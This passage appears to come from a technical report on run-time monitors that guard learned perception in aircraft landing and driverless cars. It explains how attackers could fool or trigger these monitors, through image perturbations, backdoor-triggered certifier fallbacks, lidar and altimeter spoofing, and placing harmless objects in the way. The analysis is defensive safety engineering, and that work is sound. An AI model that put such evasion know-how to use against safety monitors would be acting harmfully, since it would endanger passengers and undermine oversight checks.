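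The training-data monitor rejected nearly all the images with mild noise, even though the detector was still right on about two-thirds of them. It did much the same in dense fog. The monitor takes four measurements of the image, and none of them reflects how well the detector copes with the change.

These were ordinary degradations with no attacker, but they suggest an easy way for an attacker to force an intervention. The attacker would only need to make the scene look unusual, without fooling the detector, and the monitor would then disable a detector that was often still working. The researchers altered the images digitally, so the experiment doesn't show how hard this would be outdoors.

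Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such degradations are rare in practice. This is reasonable for accidental degradations, because the detector's error rate rose from 20% to 32% under mild noise and there is no way to tell in flight which images it still gets right. But natural rarity doesn't protect against an attacker, who can cause degradations deliberately, and neither does F3269's "acceptable false alarm rate".

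Medium frosted blur had the opposite effect. The detector's error rate nearly doubled, to 39%, but the training-data monitor accepted most of the images, and it rejected a smaller share of the images the detector got wrong than of those it got right. The blur evidently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges in most images. An attacker who wanted the monitor to miss the detector's errors would look for a change like this.

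The internal monitor did worst in severe noise, where it rejected 46% of the images the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because the monitor checks the values behind each detection, and in severe noise the detector may often find nothing, which leaves no values to check.

The operating-conditions monitor can't be triggered through the camera, but it depends on the satellite position. If the 4° limit is measured from the start of the runway, the aircraft can be about 390 m to one side at 3 nautical miles, but only 10 m at the near end of the cone. A false satellite position could therefore trigger the monitor much more easily late in the approach, when the aircraft has the least time to respond.

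### Attacks on the monitors themselves

Dario and colleagues classify adversarial images as errors on data that look ordinary, because an attacker can mislead a network with changes too small for a person to see. A training-data monitor is not meant to catch these errors, so the internal monitor has to, but they did not test it on any adversarial images.

Other researchers have attacked both kinds of monitor, but only by editing image files from collections of small photographs. They usually measure a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that it rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect monitor scores 100, guessing scores 50, and a monitor that always gets the order wrong scores 0.

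In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) altered familiar images to make monitors reject them, which corresponds to a forced intervention. They also altered unfamiliar images to make monitors accept them, which corresponds to a missed error. They changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. A standard monitor's score fell from 90.6 without an attack to 0.4 when they altered the familiar images and to 0.2 when they altered the unfamiliar ones.

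Training can make a monitor more resistant, but only to the attacks used in training. An earlier method, ATOM, trains only against unfamiliar images disguised as familiar. It scored 49.8 against that attack and 3.3 against the reverse, familiar images disguised as unfamiliar. A designer who considered only missed errors could therefore build a monitor that is still very easy to trigger falsely. HALO trains against both attacks and scored about 67 against each. This training somewhat lowered its score without an attack, to 83.4. When both attacks happened at once, HALO scored 48.9, no better than guessing.

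*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) hardened monitors without retraining the network. Its method scores 25 noisy copies of each image and rewards stable scores. Under the strongest attacks, a monitor based on the network's confidence scored 27.9 when the attacker wanted good images rejected and 3.8 when the attacker wanted bad ones accepted. The best hardened monitor scored about 59 in both cases. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it would still accept more than 80% of unfamiliar ones. Running 25 copies of every frame also takes a lot of computation for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

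Confidence is a particularly poor guide under attack, because many attacks work by making the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a confidence score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 2.3 under the strongest attack, meaning that attacked images nearly always received higher confidence than clean ones. A score based on whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the image reached 73. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one network and had a better average result under attack than any of 15 existing methods. Neither result shows how the new score would perform against an attack designed around it. The consistency study does not claim robustness, and *TriScore* reports only attacks that were not adapted to the monitor.

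An attacker may also act long before the flight, while the network is being trained. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz and Kwiatkowska, 2021) studies certifiers, which check whether small changes to an input could have altered the network's answer. If the check fails, a fallback takes over. By interfering with the network's training, Lorenz and Kwiatkowska could make the check fail on demand. They describe this as the first demonstration that an adversary can deliberately trigger such a fallback. This matters for run-time assurance because developers hope to retrain the network after approval without much new evidence, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to tamper with it.

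None of these studies used runway images or the simple monitors that Dario and colleagues built, so the scores don't carry over directly. But *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect trouble. It works out when a monitor can keep its guarantee if an attacker controls some of its measurements. The paper applies this to mobile phone networks, but the mathematics is general. For noise-free measurements, a monitor that intervenes only when necessary can stay safe against an attacker who controls any *q* channels if and only if, after any 2*q* channels are removed, the rest still determine whether the system is safe.

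The factor of two arises because the monitor cannot determine which channel is false, as when two position sources disagree. Any monitor must then either interrupt some safe flights or miss some unsafe ones. If each sensor gives the aircraft's position by itself, protecting against one hostile sensor requires three sensors, and protecting against two requires five.

The training-data monitor and the internal monitor both get their information from the same image as the detector, so adding more monitors of this kind doesn't add a channel. A source that the attacker can't influence helps most. Al-Eryani shows that if the trusted channels determine safety by themselves, the monitor can tolerate corruption of all the others at once. In the network studied, three trusted counters were enough and raised the number of hostile channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

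Al-Eryani also points out that the strongest attack needs no forged data. A phone can accurately report poor reception that its owner has caused on purpose. Similarly, if someone shines a bright light at a landing aircraft, the camera records it correctly and the training-data monitor correctly flags the image as unusual, so authenticating the camera's data would not help.

### From rejected frames to a disconnect

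Dario and colleagues judge each image separately, but a sensible design would not abandon a landing because of one bad frame. Designers usually wait until an error persists. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of faults in object detectors, counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames. The 15-frame window is based on a critical reaction time of about half a second at 30 frames a second.

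Such a rule can remove many false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), false fire alarms fell from 52% to 4%, mainly because the system waited for several consecutive frames before raising an alarm.

For the runway monitors, the benefit depends on whether rejections are independent from frame to frame. The internal monitor rejects 8% of correct images. If frames were independent, the chance of 10 rejections in 15 frames (half a second) would be about 3 in 100 million, or roughly 4 in a million over a one-minute approach. All three monitors together reject 39% of correct images. Under the same assumption, the chance would be 2.8% in each half-second, and 97% of one-minute approaches would include at least one disconnect.

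In practice, though, a scene hardly changes between frames. If all the frames of an approach passed or failed together, the persistence rule would make no difference, and the three monitors would disable the detector on 39% of the approaches where it worked. Extra frames added little in *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for networks that detect objects in three dimensions. With the threshold set to catch 95% of errors, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

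Under a sustained attack, the persistence rule adds only a short delay. If mild noise makes the monitor reject 99.7% of correct frames, the monitor will reach ten rejections in about a third of a second.

Even then, the aircraft can continue for a while. Klushyn and colleagues feed the camera's position estimate into a Kalman filter, which combines readings from several sensors with a prediction of how the aircraft moves. When the camera drops out, the filter can keep using the inertial sensors, which is called *coasting*. An information paper for an air navigation conference of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes how aircraft could coast through the final stages of a landing after losing satellite signals, improving availability and continuity. According to a companion ICAO paper, inertial sensors drift, so coasting helps little where the required accuracy is tight.

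The drift formulas from the taxiing example give a rough estimate of how long coasting might last. With a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the position error reaches 5 m after 23 seconds. At 70 m/s the aircraft covers 1.6 km in that time and descends about 85 m on a 3° path. If the landing can tolerate an error of at most 5 m, an aircraft that loses the camera below 85 m can coast to the runway. If an attack begins higher up and doesn't stop, the error will exceed 5 m before the aircraft lands, and the system has to disconnect or go around. Coasting therefore protects well against a brief disturbance at any height, but against a sustained one only near the ground.

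It also assumes that the filter's estimate was right when coasting began. Suppose an attacker first makes the camera's estimate drift sideways by 0.5 m/s, slowly enough for the monitor to accept it, and the filter adopts this as the aircraft's velocity. If the monitor then rejects the camera, the filter keeps the false velocity and adds another 10 m of error in 20 seconds. To correct this, the filter would need another source of position or velocity.

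Some filters will eventually accept an error that persists. *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026) describes a small drone that uses a camera to land on a moving platform. One of its filters rejects any height measurement that differs from the prediction by more than 12 cm, but after three rejections in a row it restarts from the current measurement. The restart prevents the filter from rejecting correct measurements indefinitely when its own estimate is wrong. However, a false height that lasted long enough would become the new starting point.

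So persistence can count as evidence for or against a measurement. A sustained false signal leads to a disconnect in a monitor that counts rejections and to a missed error in a filter that restarts. A designer could avoid the missed error by letting the filter restart only when an independent sensor agrees with the new measurement.

### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error rate to a network's output without knowing how the network works. Dario and colleagues list it among the methods for internal monitors. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the boxes a detector draws around runways, because the next network needs a crop that contains the entire runway. Standard detectors almost never provide one, since even a very accurate box usually cuts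 off a few pixels.

The method widens every box by an amount learned from a set of *calibration* images with known answers:

1. Run the detector on the *n* calibration images and record how far each side of the true box lies outside the predicted one.
2. Choose the permitted failure rate *α* and divide it equally among the four sides.
3. For each side, sort the errors and take the one at position (1 − *α*/4)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
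4. Move that side of every new box outwards by this amount.

For *α* = 0.3 and 999 calibration images, the margin for each side is the 925th smallest error. The widened box contains the whole runway with at least 70% probability.

Zouzou and colleagues tested two detectors with two kinds of margin, one a fixed number of pixels and the other a percentage of the box's size. The widened boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, slightly above the 70% target. The average margins were 7 to 12 pixels on each side.

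A 70% guarantee is far below what a landing needs, and stricter guarantees need wider boxes and more data. The position in step 3 can't be larger than *n*, so the method needs at least 4/*α* − 1 calibration images. That is about 4,000 for a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about four billion for one in a billion. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it would still hold if the detector succeeded on every frame at seven airports and failed on every frame at three.

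It also assumes that the new images are *exchangeable* with the calibration images, as if both had been drawn in random order from the same pool. Zouzou and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations. It can fail even without an attacker, for example at an airport that looks unlike those in the calibration set.

An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. With a fixed margin of 9 pixels, a box that an attack has shifted by 40 pixels gets the same margin as any other, so the expanded box misses part of the runway and the margin doesn't reveal the error. Zouzou and colleagues mention newer versions of the method that keep their guarantee under attack, for example by using networks whose output can change only so much for a given change in the input. Such a guarantee holds only up to an assumed limit on how much the attacker changes the image.

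*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) starts from the observation that the conformal guarantee is void exactly when an attack is under way. Its monitor protects software that plans jet engine maintenance, and it adds a check based on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life can't go up. The monitor referred 2.7% of cases to a human on normal data, but an attacker trying to disable the system could force it to refer about 96%. The paper calls this attack loud because people would soon notice it. Maintenance staff can then investigate while the engine waits, but the crew of a landing aircraft would have to go around before anyone could investigate.

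## A verified obstacle check, from cars to vertical landing

A vehicle can check a learned detector without a camera if it has a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. A simple program finds obstacles in the laser data by geometry alone, and engineers can prove which obstacles it will always find. Bansal, Kim and colleagues built such a check for driverless cars in *Perception Simplex* (2022). The group, which includes Sha, has since adapted it to air taxis and, in 2026, let the learned detector and the verified program exchange information.

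The researchers chose to focus on obstacles because of past fatal crashes. They list four, all involving cars under automated control and all with public investigation reports. In each crash, the software failed to detect something in the road or ignored it. The obstacles were two trucks, a crash barrier and a pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying.

### What the check has to find

A driving network reports what each object is, how big it is and where it may go next, but avoiding a collision takes much less information. Bansal and colleagues show that a vehicle can avoid obstacles using only the total area they occupy, so the check does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a post. Height matters only for determining whether the car fits underneath. The check then needs only the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and the stretch of road that it blocks. Underestimating the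 distance makes the car brake too early, but overestimating it is dangerous, so the researchers allow an error of at most 10 cm plus 5% of the distance.

The check uses an existing program called Depth Clustering. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and the program works up each column of returns from the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground. It calculates the slope of the line from each return to the next. On flat ground the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the program marks that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

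Suppose a lidar is 2.2 m above the road, and three neighbouring beams would reach flat ground at 20, 22 and 24.4 m. A box stands 21 m away. The lowest beam hits the road 1 m in front of the box, and the middle beam hits the box 0.1 m above the road. The slope between these two points is only 5.7°, which passes as ground. The top beam is 0.31 m above the road when it reaches the box. If the box is taller than that, the top beam hits it directly above the middle one, and the slope between those two points is 90°.

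The proof generalises this example. If two beams hit a vertical face and the slope at the first is *α*, the two changes of slope are *α* and 90° − *α*. One of them must be at least 45°, far above the threshold, so the program always detects an obstacle that two beams hit. The researchers use this to calculate the smallest obstacle that the program is sure to find at each distance. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, that size stays below half a metre out to 75 m. This "detectability model", which the group first set out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), also covers sloping faces, raised obstacles, sloping ground and small range errors.

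The guarantee needs three conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range produces a recordable return from the first thing it meets.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which takes about 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. Waymo's main lidar cannot meet this condition closer than 6.7 m, so nearby obstacles need lower sensors.

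The first condition is the hardest to ensure. Fog, smoke, dust and rain weaken the beams, and the researchers allow for this by shortening the assumed range, to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. They make no such allowance for surfaces deliberately made extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent, and they explicitly exclude lidar spoofing, in which an attacker sends false laser signals. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from ground, not the later steps that group the points and filter noise.

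### Braking within the detection range

Whenever either detector updates its output, the safety software goes through the obstacles that the geometric check has found. If the learned detector's output covers an obstacle, the software moves on to the next one. If not, it calculates whether the car could hit the obstacle within the time the car needs to stop, and if so, it applies the brakes.

This works only if the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With a usable detection distance *D*, deceleration *a* and delay *L*, the highest safe speed is

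*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

This is the stopping formula from the start of the report, with the distance covered during the delay added. For the simulated test car, with *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a *D* of about 21 m. The lidar's range was 100 m, but beyond about 21 m its beams were too far apart to guarantee detecting the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high. If haze cut the lidar's range to 10 m, the limit would fall to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, with a range of 1 m, it would be 3.6 m/s.

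The delay of 0.01 s looks optimistic. In the researchers' timing tests, the two stages of the safety software took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds. Using their sum, 0.048 s, as the delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

The guarantee covers obstacles that the learned detector has missed, if they are stationary or moving away. As with the original Simplex, the cause of the error does not matter as long as the monitor's own data, which here comes from the lidar, is sound.

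The check tests only whether the learned detector has reported the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The safety software brakes until the detector reports the deer, then hands back control even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving into other traffic might be worse. This protects less against malicious software than the original Simplex does, because a hijacked driving program could report every obstacle correctly and still drive into one.

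### Evidence from recorded and simulated driving

The researchers ran the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. They inspected the other 163 by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. The result agrees with the proof but is weak evidence of a very low miss rate, because the same vehicles appear in many successive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

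The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. Some runs used Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, on its own. In others, the car braked from the start, which is the best possible response. In the rest, Perception Simplex guarded Apollo while the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects. Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as braking from the start when the car started below the speed limit, but more collisions when it started above the limit.

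The paper does not report how often the check intervenes needlessly. In one fault-free run past a vehicle in the next lane, the car braked more with the check than without it, though most false detections were brief and hardly changed its speed. In the high-speed runs, false detections prevented some collisions by making the car brake early.

### Stopping in the air

Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, moved the lidar to the underside of an air taxi. If the check finds an obstacle in the landing path that the learned detector missed, the aircraft stops descending and hovers. The same formula limits the rate of descent. The lidar takes one sample per degree as it turns, and the simplified guarantee requires two returns from each obstacle. If the gaps between the lasers are no wider than a degree, the check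 is certain to find an obstacle 1 m across only within about 29 m of the lidar.

The main novelty is that the controller estimates the current value of *a*, the aircraft's ability to slow down, in flight by comparing measured motion with predicted motion. A fixed value would have to allow for the worst case, which the researchers take to be a 6 m/s wind, 10% extra mass and two failed engines, and would be 1.34 m/s². The in-flight estimate averaged 4.25 m/s² in the tests. Ignoring delays, this higher value raises the permitted descent rate by 78%. Using the in-flight estimate also cut the time for a simulated landing from 100 m by 34%.

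The estimate can also be out of date. If wind or a failure suddenly reduces the aircraft's braking ability from 4.25 to 1.34 m/s², its stopping distance more than triples, and the aircraft is going too fast until it slows down. Bansal and colleagues argue that a collision would also require an obstacle to be in the way during that time. This argument is reasonable for chance events, but less so if someone can choose when to put an obstacle there.

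To limit such errors, the software keeps a short history of estimates and uses the lowest one. A false low reading therefore slows the descent immediately, while a false high one has no effect until the older values have dropped out of the history. An attacker who could disturb the motion sensors would find it easier to delay a landing than to make it dangerous.

The simulated aircraft stopped above the obstacle when it was directly below or 2 m to the side. When the obstacle was 3 m to the side, outside the landing path, the aircraft landed normally. There were no collisions. However, the researchers did not build a learned detector for these tests. They assumed that the learned side had missed everything the lidar check found. The results therefore show that the fallback works, but not how often the two detectors would disagree when there is no obstacle.

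### False and missing laser returns

In the car, an error goes uncaught only if both detectors fail. The geometric check cannot find an obstacle whose surface returns no laser light, but a learned detector that also uses cameras still might. A false laser return is more likely to succeed as an attack, because it can stop the car whether or not it fools the learned detector. If the learned detector also reports the phantom obstacle, the driving software will normally stop for it. If the learned detector correctly ignores it, the safety software treats the disagreement as a missed obstacle and brakes.

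A small error in the measured distance is enough to create a false obstacle. In the box example, with the road now empty, the middle beam should reach the ground at 22 m. If a false signal makes that return appear to come from 20.5 m, the slope becomes 17° and the program marks an obstacle. The noise filters might remove a single false point, so an attacker would probably have to falsify several at once.

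The landing version has two further weaknesses, both of which follow from its published rules. In the simulation, the slope test did not detect the obstacle directly below the aircraft. The aircraft stopped only because of a second test, which compares the lidar's downward distance with the height above the pad measured by the aircraft's position sensors. That test relies on a correct altitude. With a permitted difference of 1 m, an altitude reading 2 m too high makes an empty pad look obstructed, and the aircraft hovers. If the reading is 2 m too low, a flat-topped object 2.5 m high can pass as the pad.

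The other weakness is that if the lidar gets no return from the centre of the pad, the software treats the pad as still out of range and every other return as an obstacle. A very absorbent covering on the pad could therefore cause the software to classify the surrounding ground as obstacles. The software could use the altitude to calculate that the pad should be in range, but it still couldn't confirm that the pad was clear.

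### Letting the learned side inform the check

Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for one that the car would safely pass. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by sending information both ways.

The verified side can report the obstacle to the driving software and request a new plan before braking. It checks the new plan too, and applies its own fallback if that plan is unsafe. This lets the learned side revise its plan without weakening the check.

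Passing information from the network to the verified side needs more care, because the verified side now uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The verified side brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Releasing the throttle serves the same purpose as the SLOW command in the taxiing system.

The researchers tested this in simulation, with ten runs for each design and each obstacle position. They made the learned driver miss the obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver alone hit it every time, while both guarded versions always stopped. When it was in the next lane, no design hit it, and the results differed in how often the car finished its route:

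| Design | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Ten runs is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as one against seven. In a different simulator, the researchers put an obstacle in the car's lane to test the request for a new plan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs because the planner often changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

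### Whether the lane estimate weakens the guarantee

Bansal and colleagues prove that the verified side may use a learned output if that output is independent of the learned function being checked, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. They rule out anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because an error in that input could disable both the detector and its check.

If the network misses an obstacle but the lane estimate is correct, the car provably remains safe. If both are wrong, neither Perception Simplex nor its successor guarantees anything. The new link does not change this guarantee, but the researchers' own formulas show that it weakens protection in cases the guarantee does not cover. They nevertheless conclude that the link adds no failure modes.

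Let *f*₁ be the chance that a wrong lane estimate leads to an unsafe outcome by itself, and *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing intervenes. Let *f*₃ be the chance that the wrong lane estimate makes the verified side fail. With both errors present, the chance of an unsafe outcome is *f*₁ under Perception Simplex and

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

under Synergistic Simplex. The following table uses the illustrative values *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5.

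| Design | Obstacle missed, lane correct | Obstacle missed, lane wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 90% | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0% | 56% |

An attacker would look for a lane error that reliably makes the verified side fail, which pushes *f*₃ towards 1. In this model, the last figure then rises to 92%, the same as with no check. The cooperation therefore lets the unverified side influence the verified one. A false lane estimate can't hide an obstacle from the lidar check, but it can place the obstacle in the next lane, so the car only releases the throttle instead of braking.

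The attacker still has to cause both errors, but that may be easier than the word "independent" suggests, because in the tested system a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar. The definition of independence only rules out one output feeding into the other, so outputs with a common source still qualify. The experiments assumed correct lane estimates, so they provide no evidence about how hard it is to cause both errors.

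The new design should be no worse than the old one for forced interventions. Perception Simplex already treats its whole field of view as the car's own lane, so a false lane estimate cannot make the car brake for anything the old design would have ignored. A designer could keep most of the new design's benefit and limit the danger by always braking for obstacles in the strip directly ahead of the car and using the lane estimate only outside that strip.

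### Harmless objects that stop a car for good

A car may also stop needlessly when all its sensors and detectors are correct. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for such cases in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They wrote down situations in which a car should keep going, such as when every stationary object is off the road. An automated search then moved objects around within those limits until the software gave up. It found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. These are some of them:

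| Software | Harmless objects | Rule that causes the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Boxes on both sides of a 2.7 m lane | Keeps 0.4 m clear of every object | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Boxes on both sides of a road up to 4.35 m wide | Keeps 1.2 m clear | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Two parked bicycles near a four-way stop | Counts bicycles within 5 m of a lane's centre as waiting traffic | Never sets off |
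| Apollo | A car following closely in the same lane | Counts vehicles within 2.5 m of the next lane's centre as being in it | Never changes lane |

In the first case, two buffers of 0.4 m reduce a 2.7 m lane to 1.9 m. This is less than the 2.11 m that the software uses as the car's width, so it classifies an empty lane as blocked.

In a simulation of the Autoware case, the car stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5 m lane. When they ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data, it returned a stop decision for every frame.

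A better sensor would not help, because the attacker falsifies nothing. Al-Eryani's example, a phone whose poor reception is reported accurately, relies on the same gap. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overcautious rules and only one to a probable programming error. They warn that smaller buffers might make the car less safe, and suggest buffers that shrink as it slows down. A car passing two boxes at walking pace needs less clearance than one at full speed.

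Perception Simplex has a similar weakness. It failed to finish nine of ten routes because of an obstacle in the next lane. The researchers placed the obstacle as a test, but someone else could place one to block a road.

### Traffic cones and trapped taxis

People have stopped driverless cars this way on real streets. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel urged San Franciscans to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise taxis, in a protest called "Week of Cone" (Fortune, 2023). The group objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. According to KQED, a car with a cone on it flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was. A Mission Local reporter watched activists stop one car from each company in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The activists said company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes to free the cars.

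The protesters needed no knowledge of the software, and the same trick worked on two companies' cars. The trick also shows how much recovery matters, because removing a cone takes a second but the car has to wait for someone to do it. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones even though they were not blocking its way. Remote operators intervened twice and made things worse, and a road crew had to come, which delayed the trip by more than ten minutes.

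A car that cannot leave can also endanger its passengers. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandals attacked a Waymo and left the passenger inside helpless. In November 2026, police and company officials said that a man in Denver had been trapping Waymos and then throwing eggs at them (*A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos*, Slashdot, 2026).

### Hovering, diverting and flying on

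A taxiing aircraft can use the car's fallback almost unchanged. If it brakes at 2 m/s² after a total delay of 0.7 s, as in the earlier examples, and detects obstacles at 21 m, as the simulated car does, it would have to stay below about 7.9 m/s. It would also be vulnerable to the same trick, since a harmless object beside a narrow taxiway could delay it.

An air taxi that can hover can do something close to stopping, but only while its energy lasts. The 2023 design returns control to the learned side when the disagreement ends, for example because the obstacle has moved. If the obstacle stays in the landing path, the aircraft needs human help, possibly from a remote operator. A car can wait ten minutes for help, but a hovering aircraft may not be able to. It therefore needs a time limit, after which it climbs and flies to another pad, and enough reserve energy to get there. A car blocked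 on a single-lane road has no such alternative. An operator can also fence off a landing pad more easily than a street.

The speed formula lets a car cope with a short detection range by driving slowly, but an aeroplane on final approach cannot stop or slow below its minimum flying speed. At 70 m/s, an aeroplane that pulls up at 2 m/s² needs 3.2 seconds to rise 10 m above its previous path. Including a one-second delay before the pull-up, it travels about 290 m. If it first detected an obstacle at 100 m, the full range of the simulated car's lidar, it would have risen less than 20 cm on reaching it.

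The geometric check could still work for an aeroplane if a sensor with a much longer range met the same conditions. The fallback would be a go-around.

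## Pilots facing falsified instruments in a simulator

When a monitor rejects a camera function on final approach, the crew usually decides how to respond. The pilots can go around, land by other means, or conclude that the monitor is wrong. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested how airline pilots make such decisions when someone falsifies the signals their instruments rely on. None of the aircraft in this experiment or the similar ones below used learned perception, so the results apply to a camera function only by analogy.

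### Thirty pilots and three false signals

The researchers recruited 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been within the past few years. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator built from two gaming computers, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as the air traffic controller. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The researchers created the attacks by changing what the simulator did, without sending radio signals, but they chose attacks that seemed possible with less than $15,000 of radio equipment.

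The attacks affected three systems:

- **Terrain warning.** This system uses a radio altimeter, which times radar echoes from the ground. False echoes that arrive earlier and earlier, by about a tenth of a microsecond each second, make the ground seem to rise fast. In the simulator, a "pull up" alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the first approach and at a greater height on each later one.
- **Glideslope.** This radio beam guides the descent to the runway. The false beam led to a point 2.05 km further along, which put the aircraft 107 m too high all the way down. No alarm sounded.
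- **Collision avoidance.** This system locates nearby aircraft by radio and orders a climb or descent if one comes too close. Pilots must obey within seconds. The researchers tried to trigger ten alerts per flight with aircraft that did not exist.

| False signal | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 went around, 10 landed | Of the 20, 11 switched the system off and 8 landed with the alarm sounding. One went around again, then switched it off |
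| Glideslope | 26 went around, 4 corrected their height and landed | All 26 landed by other means, 3 of them on the third approach |
| Collision avoidance | 29 obeyed every order while the system was fully on | 26 lowered the alert level, 11 of them to standby, which turns the system off. 2 flew back to the departure airport |

(The paper's discussion puts the number who diverted at four, but its table of results lists two.)

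No flight ended in an accident. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which ones, so they were probably more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary flight. They also had no second pilot to consult, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the equipment.

### An alarm that works once

Two-thirds of the pilots went around in response to the false terrain warning on the first approach, but only one in 20 did on the second. Those who went around on the first approach did so quickly, at 404 feet on average, and called the choice automatic because the procedure requires it. Three of the pilots who landed said they would have gone around in a real aircraft. By the second approach, nearly all the pilots had decided that the alarm was false.

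An attacker who can trip the monitor of a camera function might therefore force one go-around fairly reliably, but would find it harder to force a second if the pilots can overrule the monitor. However, overruling it also removes its protection. Twelve pilots finished the flight with no terrain warning. They were over flat ground and mostly sure of their position, but the same decision among mountains would be much more dangerous.

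The collision warnings were harder to dismiss because pilots are not allowed to ignore an order to climb or descend. On average, they obeyed 4.5 orders before reducing the system to advisory messages. Many described this as a trade-off between losing protection and being constantly distracted, and one described the effect as "crying wolf". After the switch, a real aircraft on a collision course would have triggered a weaker warning or none.

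A false warning can also lead pilots to make mistakes when every instrument is working. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had pilots fly an approach that included a turn at a set distance from a radio beacon. For one group, the beacon's needle swung too early, as if the aircraft had already passed over it. On one flight in each group, the controller warned that the aircraft might be under cyber attack and took no further questions. The table shows how many pilots turned in the right place.

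| | No warning | Warning of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon correct | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Beacon falsified | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The warning seemed to help three pilots when it was true and to mislead three when it was false, but these groups are too small to establish either effect. The workload ratings show more clearly that a false warning raised workload when the beacon was correct, with the average rating rising from 24 to 37 out of 100. That is close to the 42 that pilots gave during a real attack they had been warned of.

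This suggests that the wording of a camera monitor's alerts matters. The crew can work out what to check from "Camera position disagrees with satellite position", but a vague warning leaves them to search every instrument while the aircraft descends.

### Errors with no alarm

The false glideslope resembles a missed error, since the guidance was wrong and no system raised an alert. Pilots noticed it only when they had other evidence, such as the runway's approach lights. These show two red and two white when the aircraft is at the right height, and four white when it is too high, but the pilots could not see them until they came out of cloud at around 1,000 feet. The average go-around began at 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown. Some pilots said that a beam leading to a point short of the runway would be far more dangerous, because the approach might look normal until very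 late.

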